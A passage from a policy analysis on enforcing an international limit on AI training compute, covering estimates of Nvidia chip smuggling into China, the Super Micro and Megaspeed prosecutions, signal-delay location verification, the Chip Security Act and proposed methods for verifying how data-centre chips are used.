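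The rental rule covers a data centre once its Chinese customers have access to 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, these would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 38 days. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips abroad, but its threshold is well above what the MIRI draft would require.

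### Epoch AI's estimate

Every total for smuggled chips is extrapolated from known cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates this total in two ways, from the chips that went missing outside China and from the chips on sale inside it.

Epoch AI based its diversion estimate on cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had left legitimate channels, excluding attempts known to have failed. These cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90% of the H100-equivalents: servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro (141,000) and chips apparently missing from Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore (111,000).

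Some allegations are false or exaggerated, and some diverted chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore counted between half and all of the Super Micro servers, and anywhere from none to all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It also cut the total by around a fifth for inaccurate reporting. Then it scaled the result up for cases that nobody had noticed, using a detection rate with a median of 25% and a 90% range of 10 to 80%. (A footnote gives the upper end as 60%.)

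Epoch AI's model repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain quantity, but a single calculation with middle values shows how it works. Three-quarters of the Super Micro servers, half the Megaspeed chips and all the smaller cases come to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Subtracting a fifth leaves 153,000, and dividing by a detection rate of 25% gives about 610,000, compared with the model's median of 530,000. With a detection rate of 10%, the same calculation gives 1.5 million, and with 80% it gives 190,000. Epoch AI's 90% interval for this method runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about the detection rate is enough to explain nearly all of that range.

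Epoch AI based that rate partly on its estimates of detection for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), not on data on chips. It assumed a higher rate than for some other illegal trades because catching one repeat offender can expose years of earlier deals. That assumption is reasonable for estimating how many chips were smuggled, but too optimistic for predicting detection under a training limit. A shipment that investigators reconstruct two years later counts as detected, even though its buyer could have finished a forbidden training run long before then.

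The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling these chips is not illegal there, so reporters can find the sellers. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. For 2024, the midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, which would give 120,000 chips.

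Epoch AI allowed for bigger sellers during the H20 ban of April to July 2025, because the Financial Times had reported that one sold almost $400 million worth of chips in those months. It also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers like these and the rest go to users by private arrangement. The resulting estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

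Epoch AI's headline figure of 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million, combines the two estimates. Combining them narrows the interval, but the full narrowing is justified only if their errors are independent. They are probably not quite independent, since both methods rely on a small number of newspaper investigations and may have counted some of the same chips.

Two earlier estimates are lower. Grunewald and Fist made theirs for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Aqib Zakaria of the publication ChinaTalk used it as the starting point for an estimate of 2025. Epoch AI compares them with its own medians:

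| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips smuggled in 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Roughly half the gap in computing power comes from the number of chips, and the rest from their type. Epoch AI thinks smugglers carried fewer old A100s in 2024 and more of Nvidia's newer, faster Blackwell chips in 2025. All the intervals overlap, but this agreement is weaker evidence because the estimates are not fully independent. Zakaria built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled its resale method on CNAS's.

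CNAS analysts Grunewald and Fist have also greatly underestimated smuggling before. In October 2023 they gave even odds that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median estimate for that year was about 140,000, eleven times as many. By then they had searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips and servers, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. They warn that some of the listings were probably fake.

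### Super Micro and Megaspeed

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to send Super Micro servers containing Nvidia chips to China. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. The prosecutors allege that an intermediary company ordered about $2.5 billion of servers at the men's direction and that brokers sent most of them on to China. Epoch AI notes that the only figure the prosecutors give for servers they say reached China is $510 million, for April and May 2025, although Fox News and others reported that the whole $2.5 billion went there.

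The prosecutors also say the conspirators got past inspections by showing inspectors dummy servers when the real ones were already in China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). In another case, journalists reported that an order of 2,400 H100s worth $120 million was big enough to trigger a visit from Nvidia, so the broker arranged to keep the chips in a Malaysian data centre for some weeks before they went to the Chinese buyer. Inspectors learn little from a single visit about where the chips will be a month later, which is why Grunewald and Fist want chips to prove their own location.

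Only one of the three defendants has been convicted. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges and is awaiting trial, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Chang is a fugitive. Super Micro is not a defendant and told reporters that it had cooperated with investigators, according to StratNews Global. Sun's plea confirms a smuggling conspiracy, but it does not by itself prove the $2.5 billion figure or anyone else's guilt.

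On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth man, Shuwei Shao, to the case and connected it to Megaspeed. They allege that Shao, a Chinese citizen and fugitive, used his own companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China. Some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026).

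Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, while Nvidia's survey of its sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so could be in China, in storage or somewhere else. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after its monitoring found suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive.

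A server maker had already put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025, but the alleged orders continued, including one for 1,000 servers for a customer in China, according to *Prosecutors allege $2.5 billion of servers. The loss is unbooked* (Second Order by TKN, 2026), which summarises the Justice Department's release.

The December indictment charges three individuals, not Megaspeed itself. Singapore's police found too little evidence that the company's former chief executive had committed offences over suspected false declarations, but they are still investigating the company and six other people. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, has announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips.

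In both cases, somebody became suspicious fairly early, but the authorities took a long time to act. Prosecutors announced the first Super Micro charges ten months after the shipments of spring 2025 and won their first guilty plea seven months after that. The first charges describing Megaspeed's role came about two years after the investigation into the company began. An enforcing authority that could search a site on suspicion alone might act much faster, because it would not have to wait for enough evidence for a criminal trial.

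The December charges also raise the possibility that Epoch AI's total includes some chips twice. Epoch AI counted the two cases separately because earlier reporting suggested that Megaspeed had other suppliers. If all the missing Megaspeed chips were in the Super Micro servers, the diversion estimate would fall by around 30%, but the resale estimate would not change.

Courts have so far confirmed very little of the total. Epoch AI lists 282,000 H100-equivalents but mentions a plea deal for only 1,776 of them, in a case involving a company called Hao Global. More trials may follow, since Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026, including one employee of Nvidia and two of Super Micro, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). If the charges are proven, they will be a warning for any system that relies on sales records, because three of the accused worked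 for companies that keep such records.

### A small share of a large stock

If someone gathered 660,000 H100-equivalents in one place and ran them at 40% of peak speed, they would perform 2.6×10²⁰ operations a second. They would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about an hour and 5×10²⁶ in about three weeks. The same calculation works for smaller diversions:

| Diverted chips (H100-equivalents) | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 5×10²⁶ FLOP |
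|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 (the $120 million order) | 12 days | 4 months | 17 years |
| 29,000 (the $510 million of servers) | 1 day | 10 days | 16 months |
| 290,000 (Epoch AI's low figure) | 2½ hours | 1 day | 7 weeks |
| 660,000 (its median) | 1 hour | 10 hours | 3 weeks |
| 1.6 million (its high figure) | 26 minutes | 4 hours | 9 days |

The figure of 29,000 assumes that those servers held the same mix of chips as the rest of the alleged $2.5 billion.

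Nobody has gathered all the smuggled chips in one place. Vendors described typical orders of 200 or 300 chips, and hundreds of buyers may own the smuggled chips between them. The bottom three rows therefore show what one well-organised buyer could have done with all of them. The first two rows depend little, or not at all, on one buyer having them all. A single reported order had enough chips to exceed the MIRI draft's limit in under two weeks.

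If 660,000 is 3% of the world's stock, the stock at the end of 2025 was about 22 million H100-equivalents. A violator who wants to finish in three months needs 160,000 of them (0.7% of the stock) for a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP, or 320 (about 0.0015%) for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. To rule out the larger run by this means alone, enforcers would have to reduce leakage from its recent level by a factor of about four, and to rule out the smaller one, by a factor of about 2,000. The task also gets harder as the industry grows, because 3% of the output that IFP expected from American companies in 2026 is 780,000 H100-equivalents.

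The same amount of smuggling looks much less serious if the aim is to keep China behind. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power, which implies that China had around 2 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of the world's total. Export controls probably helped to keep China's share of the total low, and a policy meant to preserve an American lead can work despite some smuggling. But a training limit is an absolute amount of computing, so a violator needs only enough chips to exceed it, however many everyone else has.

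### How far the record applies to a ban

The United States was spending very little on enforcement while this smuggling took place. BIS had $55 million for export enforcement in 2024, about 2% of the sum in the Super Micro case. Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. As of May 2024, the bureau reportedly had two Mandarin speakers on its own staff. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers could outspend the bureau by more than fifteen to one. The White House asked Congress to increase the bureau's total budget from $191 million to $313 million for 2026, which would still be very small compared with the trade it polices. With more resources, enforcement could bring the leak below 3%.

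The law has also made investigators' work harder than it would be under a ban. Anyone in most countries could buy an H100, so investigators had to show that a particular buyer meant to send it to China. Companies face criminal penalties only if they break the rules wilfully, which gives them a reason not to ask too many questions about their customers. Nvidia made 18% of its 2024 revenue from exports to Singapore, far more than local demand seemed to explain, which was grounds for suspicion but not proof of smuggling. Under the MIRI draft's 16-chip rule, Megaspeed would have faced penalties if it could not produce the missing 50,000 processors, wherever they had gone.

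China's cooperation would probably make the biggest difference. Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly prevent BIS from investigating inside China, where the trade is legal and sellers advertise online. If China joined a ban, its police could raid those sellers and question their customers. The open market would then shrink, leaving outsiders with less evidence for estimating resales. Policing would not help if the Chinese government itself were hiding chips. The export-control record contains little evidence about that case, because all the known diversion schemes went through commercial middlemen.

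A ban would also change what smugglers stand to gain. Chips in China have sold for up to twice the manufacturer's price, but Grunewald and Fist found that many cost little more than in the United States and arrived within weeks. Those buyers' foreign competitors could get the same chips legally. Under a ban, a hidden cluster could produce a model that nobody else was allowed to make, and a government or company might pay many times the market price for the chips to do that. The H20 ban of 2025 suggests that demand for smuggled chips rises when rules tighten. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China in the roughly three months it lasted.

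A ban would, however, remove some of today's demand for smuggled chips. The reported buyer of the 2,400 H100s makes electrical appliances and is unlikely to have been trying to develop superintelligence. Under the MIRI draft, companies like that could legally run existing models on chips in a monitored data centre. There would probably be fewer smugglers under a ban, but those who remained would have more money and stronger reasons to succeed.

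Any agreement would also have to account for the chips already smuggled into China. Their owners broke no Chinese law by buying them and may have no reason to hide them from their own government, but foreign inspectors have no reliable list of these owners. The MIRI draft would give China 120 days to round up the larger clusters, but the other countries could not check the result against Nvidia's sales records, which would still show many of those chips in Malaysia or Singapore.

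## Checking where chips are and what they are used for

An authority enforcing a limit on AI training has to know where the chips are, who controls them and what they are computing. Governments already check who buys AI chips, but the smuggling cases show that determined buyers can evade these checks. Engineers have demonstrated ways to check a chip's location remotely, and in November 2026 Nvidia began requiring some customers to use one of them. Methods for checking what the chips compute are much less advanced. Researchers have outlined several, but nobody appears to have built one that would satisfy a rival government.

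### Registries, permits and customer checks

A chip often passes through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller on its way to the user. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that each sale is another opportunity to smuggle it. A registry would make these sales traceable by listing each AI chip's serial number, owner and intended location, and requiring the seller to update the entry before the chip changed hands. CNAS (2025) argued that BIS could use its existing powers to demand something close to this, by requiring notice whenever anyone exports, re-exports or transfers ownership of a controlled chip.

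The MIRI draft requires permission for chip sales as well as notice. Scher and colleagues would normally approve sales between member states, as long as the coalition tracks them, and normally refuse sales to anyone outside. They would not require every chip to be registered. States would only have to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales larger than one H100-equivalent, because they expect few chips to remain outside monitored sites once the larger clusters are in them. This may be too lax, since a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 320 H100s for three months, and twenty owners who each lawfully hold sixteen would have that many between them.

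A registry also depends on honest entries. Huawei got its processor dies from TSMC through an intermediary, and a registry would have recorded the intermediary's name. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, calls for stronger and more consistent checks on resellers and distributors, and for chip makers to verify themselves that their products reach only authorised buyers. Inspectors can then visit a site and compare the chips there with the registry. Because the Super Micro case involved dummy servers, inspectors should electronically verify the identity of a random sample of chips instead of counting servers.

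The United States added customer checks and laboratory tests to its rules on chip exports to China in January 2026. BIS began to consider licences case by case for Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, and for chips of similar or lower performance, which it had previously presumed it would refuse. The seller has to certify that American customers will not face a shortage. For each product, it may send China at most half the computing power it sells in the United States. The Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to confirm the chips' performance by testing them. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that case-by-case licensing of the H200 was still in place in December.

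The test is the strongest of these conditions, because an American laboratory can repeat it and the buyer is not involved. But it shows only what the chip can do when it leaves. After delivery, the United States relies largely on the buyer's own procedures, and none of the conditions limits the size of a training run.

Knowing who owns the chips is also not enough when the owner rents them out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access through cloud companies a path of least resistance for buyers who cannot import chips. Restricting remote access means supervising how much computing power each customer accumulates and uses over time, which is much closer to what a training limit would need than border checks on chip shipments. A cloud company would have to identify the person behind each account and add up the computing power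 used across accounts that belong to the same customer.

### Measuring distance by the delay of a signal

Location verification gives the authority a check that does not depend on paperwork. The most promising method uses the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. The signature proves which chip replied, and the delay puts an upper limit on how far away it can be:

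greatest possible distance = reply time × signal speed ÷ 2

Suppose a company has registered a chip in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the trusted server is in nearby Singapore. The server sends the chip a message and receives the reply 4 milliseconds later. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round trip was at most 800 kilometres and the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. Even if the signal had travelled at its speed in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond, the chip could be no more than 600 kilometres away. It cannot be in China, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds.

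A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location, because each millisecond of unnecessary delay adds 100 kilometres to the estimated distance. If the reply takes 25 milliseconds, the chip may be in Hainan, or it may be in Johor behind a congested network. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be, but it can't prove that its owner has moved it, so somebody has to visit the site to find out.

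Satellite positioning would be more precise, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that GPS signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through data centre walls. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concluded that delay measurements would be much harder to falsify and precise enough for export controls. It estimated that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) reports that engineers have since demonstrated the method on H100s.

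The key is the weak point, because someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract it and make a different device respond as if it were that chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), propose identifying the chip by measurable features of its hardware instead. In small tests, their prototype recognised chips it had measured before with up to 100% accuracy. That is encouraging, but a test on a few chips can't establish how often two among several million would look alike.

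For a training limit, 400 kilometres is also very coarse. It is enough to keep chips out of China, but enforcing the MIRI draft requires knowing whether more than sixteen chips are in the same building. Placing trusted servers inside declared data centres would help, because a reply within a tenth of a millisecond shows that the chip is at most 10 kilometres of fibre from the server. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which neighbouring systems regularly confirm each other's presence. An inspector would learn which machines are together without knowing exactly where they are, and a smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid disrupting the confirmations.

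### What CSET concluded

The most thorough assessment of these methods is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They judged each method by whether others can verify its result, how accurate it is, how well it resists cheating and whether regulators can repeat it. They compared signal delay with five main alternatives:

- inspectors visiting the site
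- owners mailing chips in for inspection
- inspection by video
- software that keeps an inventory
- other geolocation, by GPS or by the networks a chip connects to

Only signal delay and physical inspection currently meet all four criteria, Feldgoise told Tavenner. All the other methods are too easy to cheat, and some are also inaccurate or hard to verify. The CSET team compared the two methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. In every one, signal delay was expected to detect at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspection. Its advantage grows with the number of chips, since a server can test many thousands of chips in the time an inspector takes to visit one building.

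CSET nevertheless recommends using both, with inspectors following up the leads that the signals produce. If 1% of the 5.9 million chips that Nvidia was expected to sell in 2026 stopped sending signals because of faults or network trouble, inspectors would have to separate 59,000 innocent cases from real violations. Under CSET's proposal, companies would choose their own method at first, and BIS would decide after a testing period whether to require a particular one. A single body would be responsible for knowing where every chip should be, however often the chip is resold, and an independent organisation certified by BIS would run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

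CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", which is less optimistic than IAPS's figure, but CSET is considering a permanent system with independent operators and follow-up visits. It expects location checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that they have significant shortcomings, which it thinks have had too little attention. Feldgoise says nobody can know exactly how much smuggling the extra cost to smugglers would deter.

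Other writers disagree about how much the shortcomings matter. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that chip tracking is not currently viable and might do more harm than good. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that even an insecure system gives investigators an early signal and so raises the smuggler's risk. The second argument seems stronger for export controls than for a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, which a violator could break with a few hundred missed chips. Those chips would stop responding to location checks. The authority would know that they were missing, which is a real gain over today, but it would still have to find them.

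### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own software

The United States may soon require location checks for chips by law. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. On 9 December 2026, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* reported that the House's final version of the annual defence bill included the act and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking tools. Congress was on track to pass the bill within days.

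The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism does not have to be in the chip. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier text, accepts signal-delay checks, periodic on-site audits, periodic certificates from an American company that has kept control of the chips, or another method that Commerce approves. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that any one of these would be enough. If Commerce chose audits, the law could take effect without any chip reporting its location. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could move chips before the auditors arrived. The Super Micro allegations make this objection serious.

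Chip companies have disputed whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, says Nvidia's staff told him in private technical discussions that chip tracking is feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

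Nvidia's conduct since then supports Foster. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds based outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are newer cloud providers that specialise in renting out AI chips. Fleet Intelligence had been optional since its introduction in 2025. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that a small program on the customer's servers collects data on the chips' health, integrity and inventory, and that Nvidia combines these data with signal delays to estimate where the chips are.

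Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips and is by far the largest location check in use. Even if all of those chips were B300s, they would provide less than 2% of the computing power in the world's stock at the end of 2025. Resellers may have a reason to spread it further. One told Martin (2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) that his company would readily adopt the software if promising to do so helped its Malaysian customers get export approval. But Nvidia runs the system and profits from the sales that the system checks, which is the conflict of interest that CSET wants to avoid.

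Neither the act nor Nvidia's requirement would be enough to enforce a limit on training. Both apply only to chips outside the United States, and a large part of the world's AI computing takes place inside the country. The act also leaves operators free to compute whatever they like. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the act, stresses that it may not be read as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables a chip in the wrong place. Still, a working system of trusted servers would be a useful foundation for a later agreement, and governments could learn from it how often chips that are where they should be fail to respond.

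### Finding the chips already sold

Checks on new chips do not cover the millions already in use. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to find these chips and gather them at monitored sites before relying on anything built into new ones.

Officials would first order every owner of more than 16 H100-equivalents to declare them. They would then compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. A university that bought 64 H100s in 2024 but declared only 40 would have to produce the other 24, or show who bought them or how they broke. Where the records were incomplete, officials would interview the technicians who build and maintain data centres, and send inspectors to suspicious sites.

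To encourage compliance, governments could buy chips outright or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them to a monitored site. They could also buy broken chips at a lower price and destroy them, so that nobody repairs them and uses them in secret. Owners could keep their working chips. A large data centre could stay where it is and install monitoring, while the owner of a small cluster would send it to a larger site and use it over the internet, as cloud customers already do.

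Scher and colleagues think officials could locate the biggest sites within days or weeks, although moving the chips might take longer because somebody would have to build space for them. They expect data centres with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. In one variant, owners would declare clusters above 100,000 chips in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty. This would match the pace of the search to the number of inspectors, but it would also give a dishonest government more time to hide the rest.

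Some chips would probably escape the search, especially smuggled ones. Even if the search found 98.5% of all chips, as the AI Futures Project hopes, about 330,000 H100-equivalents from the 2025 stock would remain unaccounted for. If one violator could gather them all, it could complete a training run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP in six weeks. The missing chips would probably be scattered among thousands of owners, most of whom had no such plan, so the 330,000 figure is an upper limit on the danger rather than a forecast.

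An outside government also needs to know that the search was done honestly. The MIRI draft would let foreign inspectors check samples of the sales records and request inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours. However, the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Other governments would find a refusal suspicious, but they still wouldn't know what was in the building.

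Scher and colleagues conclude that the only feasible course for now, apart from destroying AI chips, is to bring them into sites that inspectors can enter. Today's chips have weak security, and an owner can decline to install a tracking update. Officials could bundle the update with important security patches, which might get ordinary owners to install it but probably not a government. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that mechanisms able to resist secret cheating by a state would take two to five years to develop. Replacing existing chips with secure ones might take another four years, for a total of six to nine. Scher and colleagues hope that engineers could modify existing chips in one or two years instead, but only if somebody is already tracking them.

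### Catching a forbidden run in a declared data centre

Even after chips are brought into declared data centres, their use still has to be checked. For example, a declared site with 100,000 H100s serving a chatbot's customers would perform about 3.1×10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 40% of peak speed. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, would be 0.3% of that, and the operator could fit it in among the permitted work without customers noticing.

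Some training is also hard to tell from inference. Much post-training consists of having a model produce answers, scoring them and adjusting its weights based on the scores. Most of this work is inference, and only the weight adjustment is specific to training.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a Google DeepMind model, set out the first detailed scheme for checking what chips are used for. Shavit proposed that a chip's built-in software should occasionally record a snapshot of the weights in its memory, in a form inspectors could check later. The record could be a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash. The chip's owner would keep a full account of each training run, including the data, code, settings and intermediate copies of the model.

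Inspectors would later collect records from a sample of chips and ask the owner which training run each came from. To check the answer, they would take an intermediate copy of the model, repeat a short stretch of the training and see whether it produced the next copy. If it did, the owner's account would very probably be genuine, and they could use it to calculate the size of the run. If the chip had been doing inference, the recorded weights should match those of a model already on the approved list. If a record matched neither a declared run nor an approved model, inspectors would know that the chip had done undeclared work. Shavit also relied on tracking the chip supply, because the scheme works only on chips that inspectors know about.

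Sampling keeps the number of checks manageable. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days on H100s, out of the 9 million that the site provides in 90 days. A check of a random chip at a random moment therefore has a 0.32% chance of landing on the forbidden run, and the chance that *n* checks all miss it is (1 − 0.0032)ⁿ. Inspectors need about 930 checks to be 95% sure of hitting it at least once. For other cases the numbers are:

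| H100s at the site | Checks in 90 days for 10²⁴ FLOP | Checks in 90 days for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 92 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 930 | 92 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,300 | 930 |

The violator can't improve the odds by rearranging the work, because using 320 chips for three months takes the same number of chip-days as using the whole site for seven hours. But if inspectors read the records only once a quarter, they may learn of a seven-hour run nearly three months after the operator has copied the model. They would have to read the records continuously to have any chance of catching it in time. The calculation also assumes that nobody has tampered with the recording software, which is the hardest condition to meet.

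### Six layers of evidence

To address this difficulty, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a country uses its AI chips, called layers. The paper was written mainly at RAND, an American research organisation. Three layers use equipment and three rely on people. If fully developed, each could verify compliance on its own, so a country trying to cheat would have to defeat all six.

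| Layer | What it records | What inspectors compare | What they have to trust | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Traces of the code, models and data used | The traces with the owner's declaration | The chip's design, its manufacturer and its resistance to tampering | Some features common, full system unsolved |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The traffic with what the declared work should produce | The taps and the computers that analyse the traffic | Analysis unsolved |
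| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical signs | Total work done with the sum of declared jobs | The sensors, sealed server cases and analysing computers | Analysis unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | The reports with the declaration | That someone who knows will come forward | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | The answers with each other and with records | That inspectors will notice lies | Could start soon |
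| National intelligence | Information from agents, intercepts and computer networks | The findings with the declaration | Sources that other countries can't examine | In use for other purposes |

The features in the chip give the most detailed information. Secure boot, which many modern processors have, lets a chip start only with software that carries an approved signature. Confidential Computing encrypts data while the chip is working on it and can produce a signed statement of which software is running. These features protect customers from hackers, but a treaty would require more of them, because China would have to trust chips from an American designer and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. Baker and colleagues want open designs that both sides can examine, and a way to scan finished chips to confirm that they match. Neither would help with insecure chips already in use,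 some of which governments might need to replace.

Network taps can be added to existing machines. Thousands of chips training a model together constantly exchange data, and a tap on the cables would copy or summarise it. A separate computer would check whether the declared job accounts for all the traffic. Both countries could examine the tap, which is much simpler than an AI chip. The strongest versions would still need redesigned hardware next to the chip, and Baker and colleagues list analysing the traffic among the unsolved problems.

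Sensors are cruder. An inspector would use a power meter to estimate how much computing a site had done and compare that with the total for its declared jobs. Trusted computers would repeat parts of the declared jobs to check that the owner hadn't invented them. But if the site with 100,000 H100s ran at 41% of peak speed and the inspector assumed 40%, the error over 90 days would be nearly 8×10²⁴ FLOP, or about eight times the MIRI limit. Sensors might reveal that a third of a data centre was doing undeclared work, but they are unlikely to detect a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a site of this size.

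The methods that rely on people need little new technology. A secret run in a busy data centre may require engineers, operators and managers to keep quiet, and any of them could report it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but can't say how well they would work, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. A state can keep employees loyal by threatening their families, so the MIRI draft provides for asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

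Several imperfect layers of verification can be strong together. If three layers each missed a violation one time in five and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it less than 1% of the time. But their failures might be related, because a government that wanted to cheat would control the building, employ or supervise the staff, and perhaps make the chips. Baker and colleagues expect the layers that use equipment to remain possible to circumvent until researchers make substantial progress. They base their assessment on existing research and 18 expert interviews, not on trials in which someone tried to cheat.

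Ben Harack and colleagues at the University of Oxford were somewhat more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), concluding that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology. This is compatible with Baker and colleagues' view, because a system that needs no scientific breakthrough may still take years to build and test. Baker and colleagues' proposals also cover only computing that uses thousands of AI chips for months. Just 320 chips could reach the MIRI draft's limit, so the draft's inspectors would need more sensitive methods than Baker and colleagues describe.

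### Checking a model without seeing it

The owner of a data centre has good reasons to refuse even a perfect inspection. A model's weights are a file that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, and an inspector who copied it would have the model. The training data and code are also valuable, and customers' conversations pass through the same chips. Governments would worry even more about their military systems, because an inspection could expose the same kinds of information to a rival's spies.

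Hashes solve part of the problem. At the time of training, the owner can give an inspector the hash of a model or dataset without revealing its contents. The owner then cannot substitute a different file later without the inspector noticing. But a hash does not prove that the file is what the owner claims, so a machine still has to examine the original.

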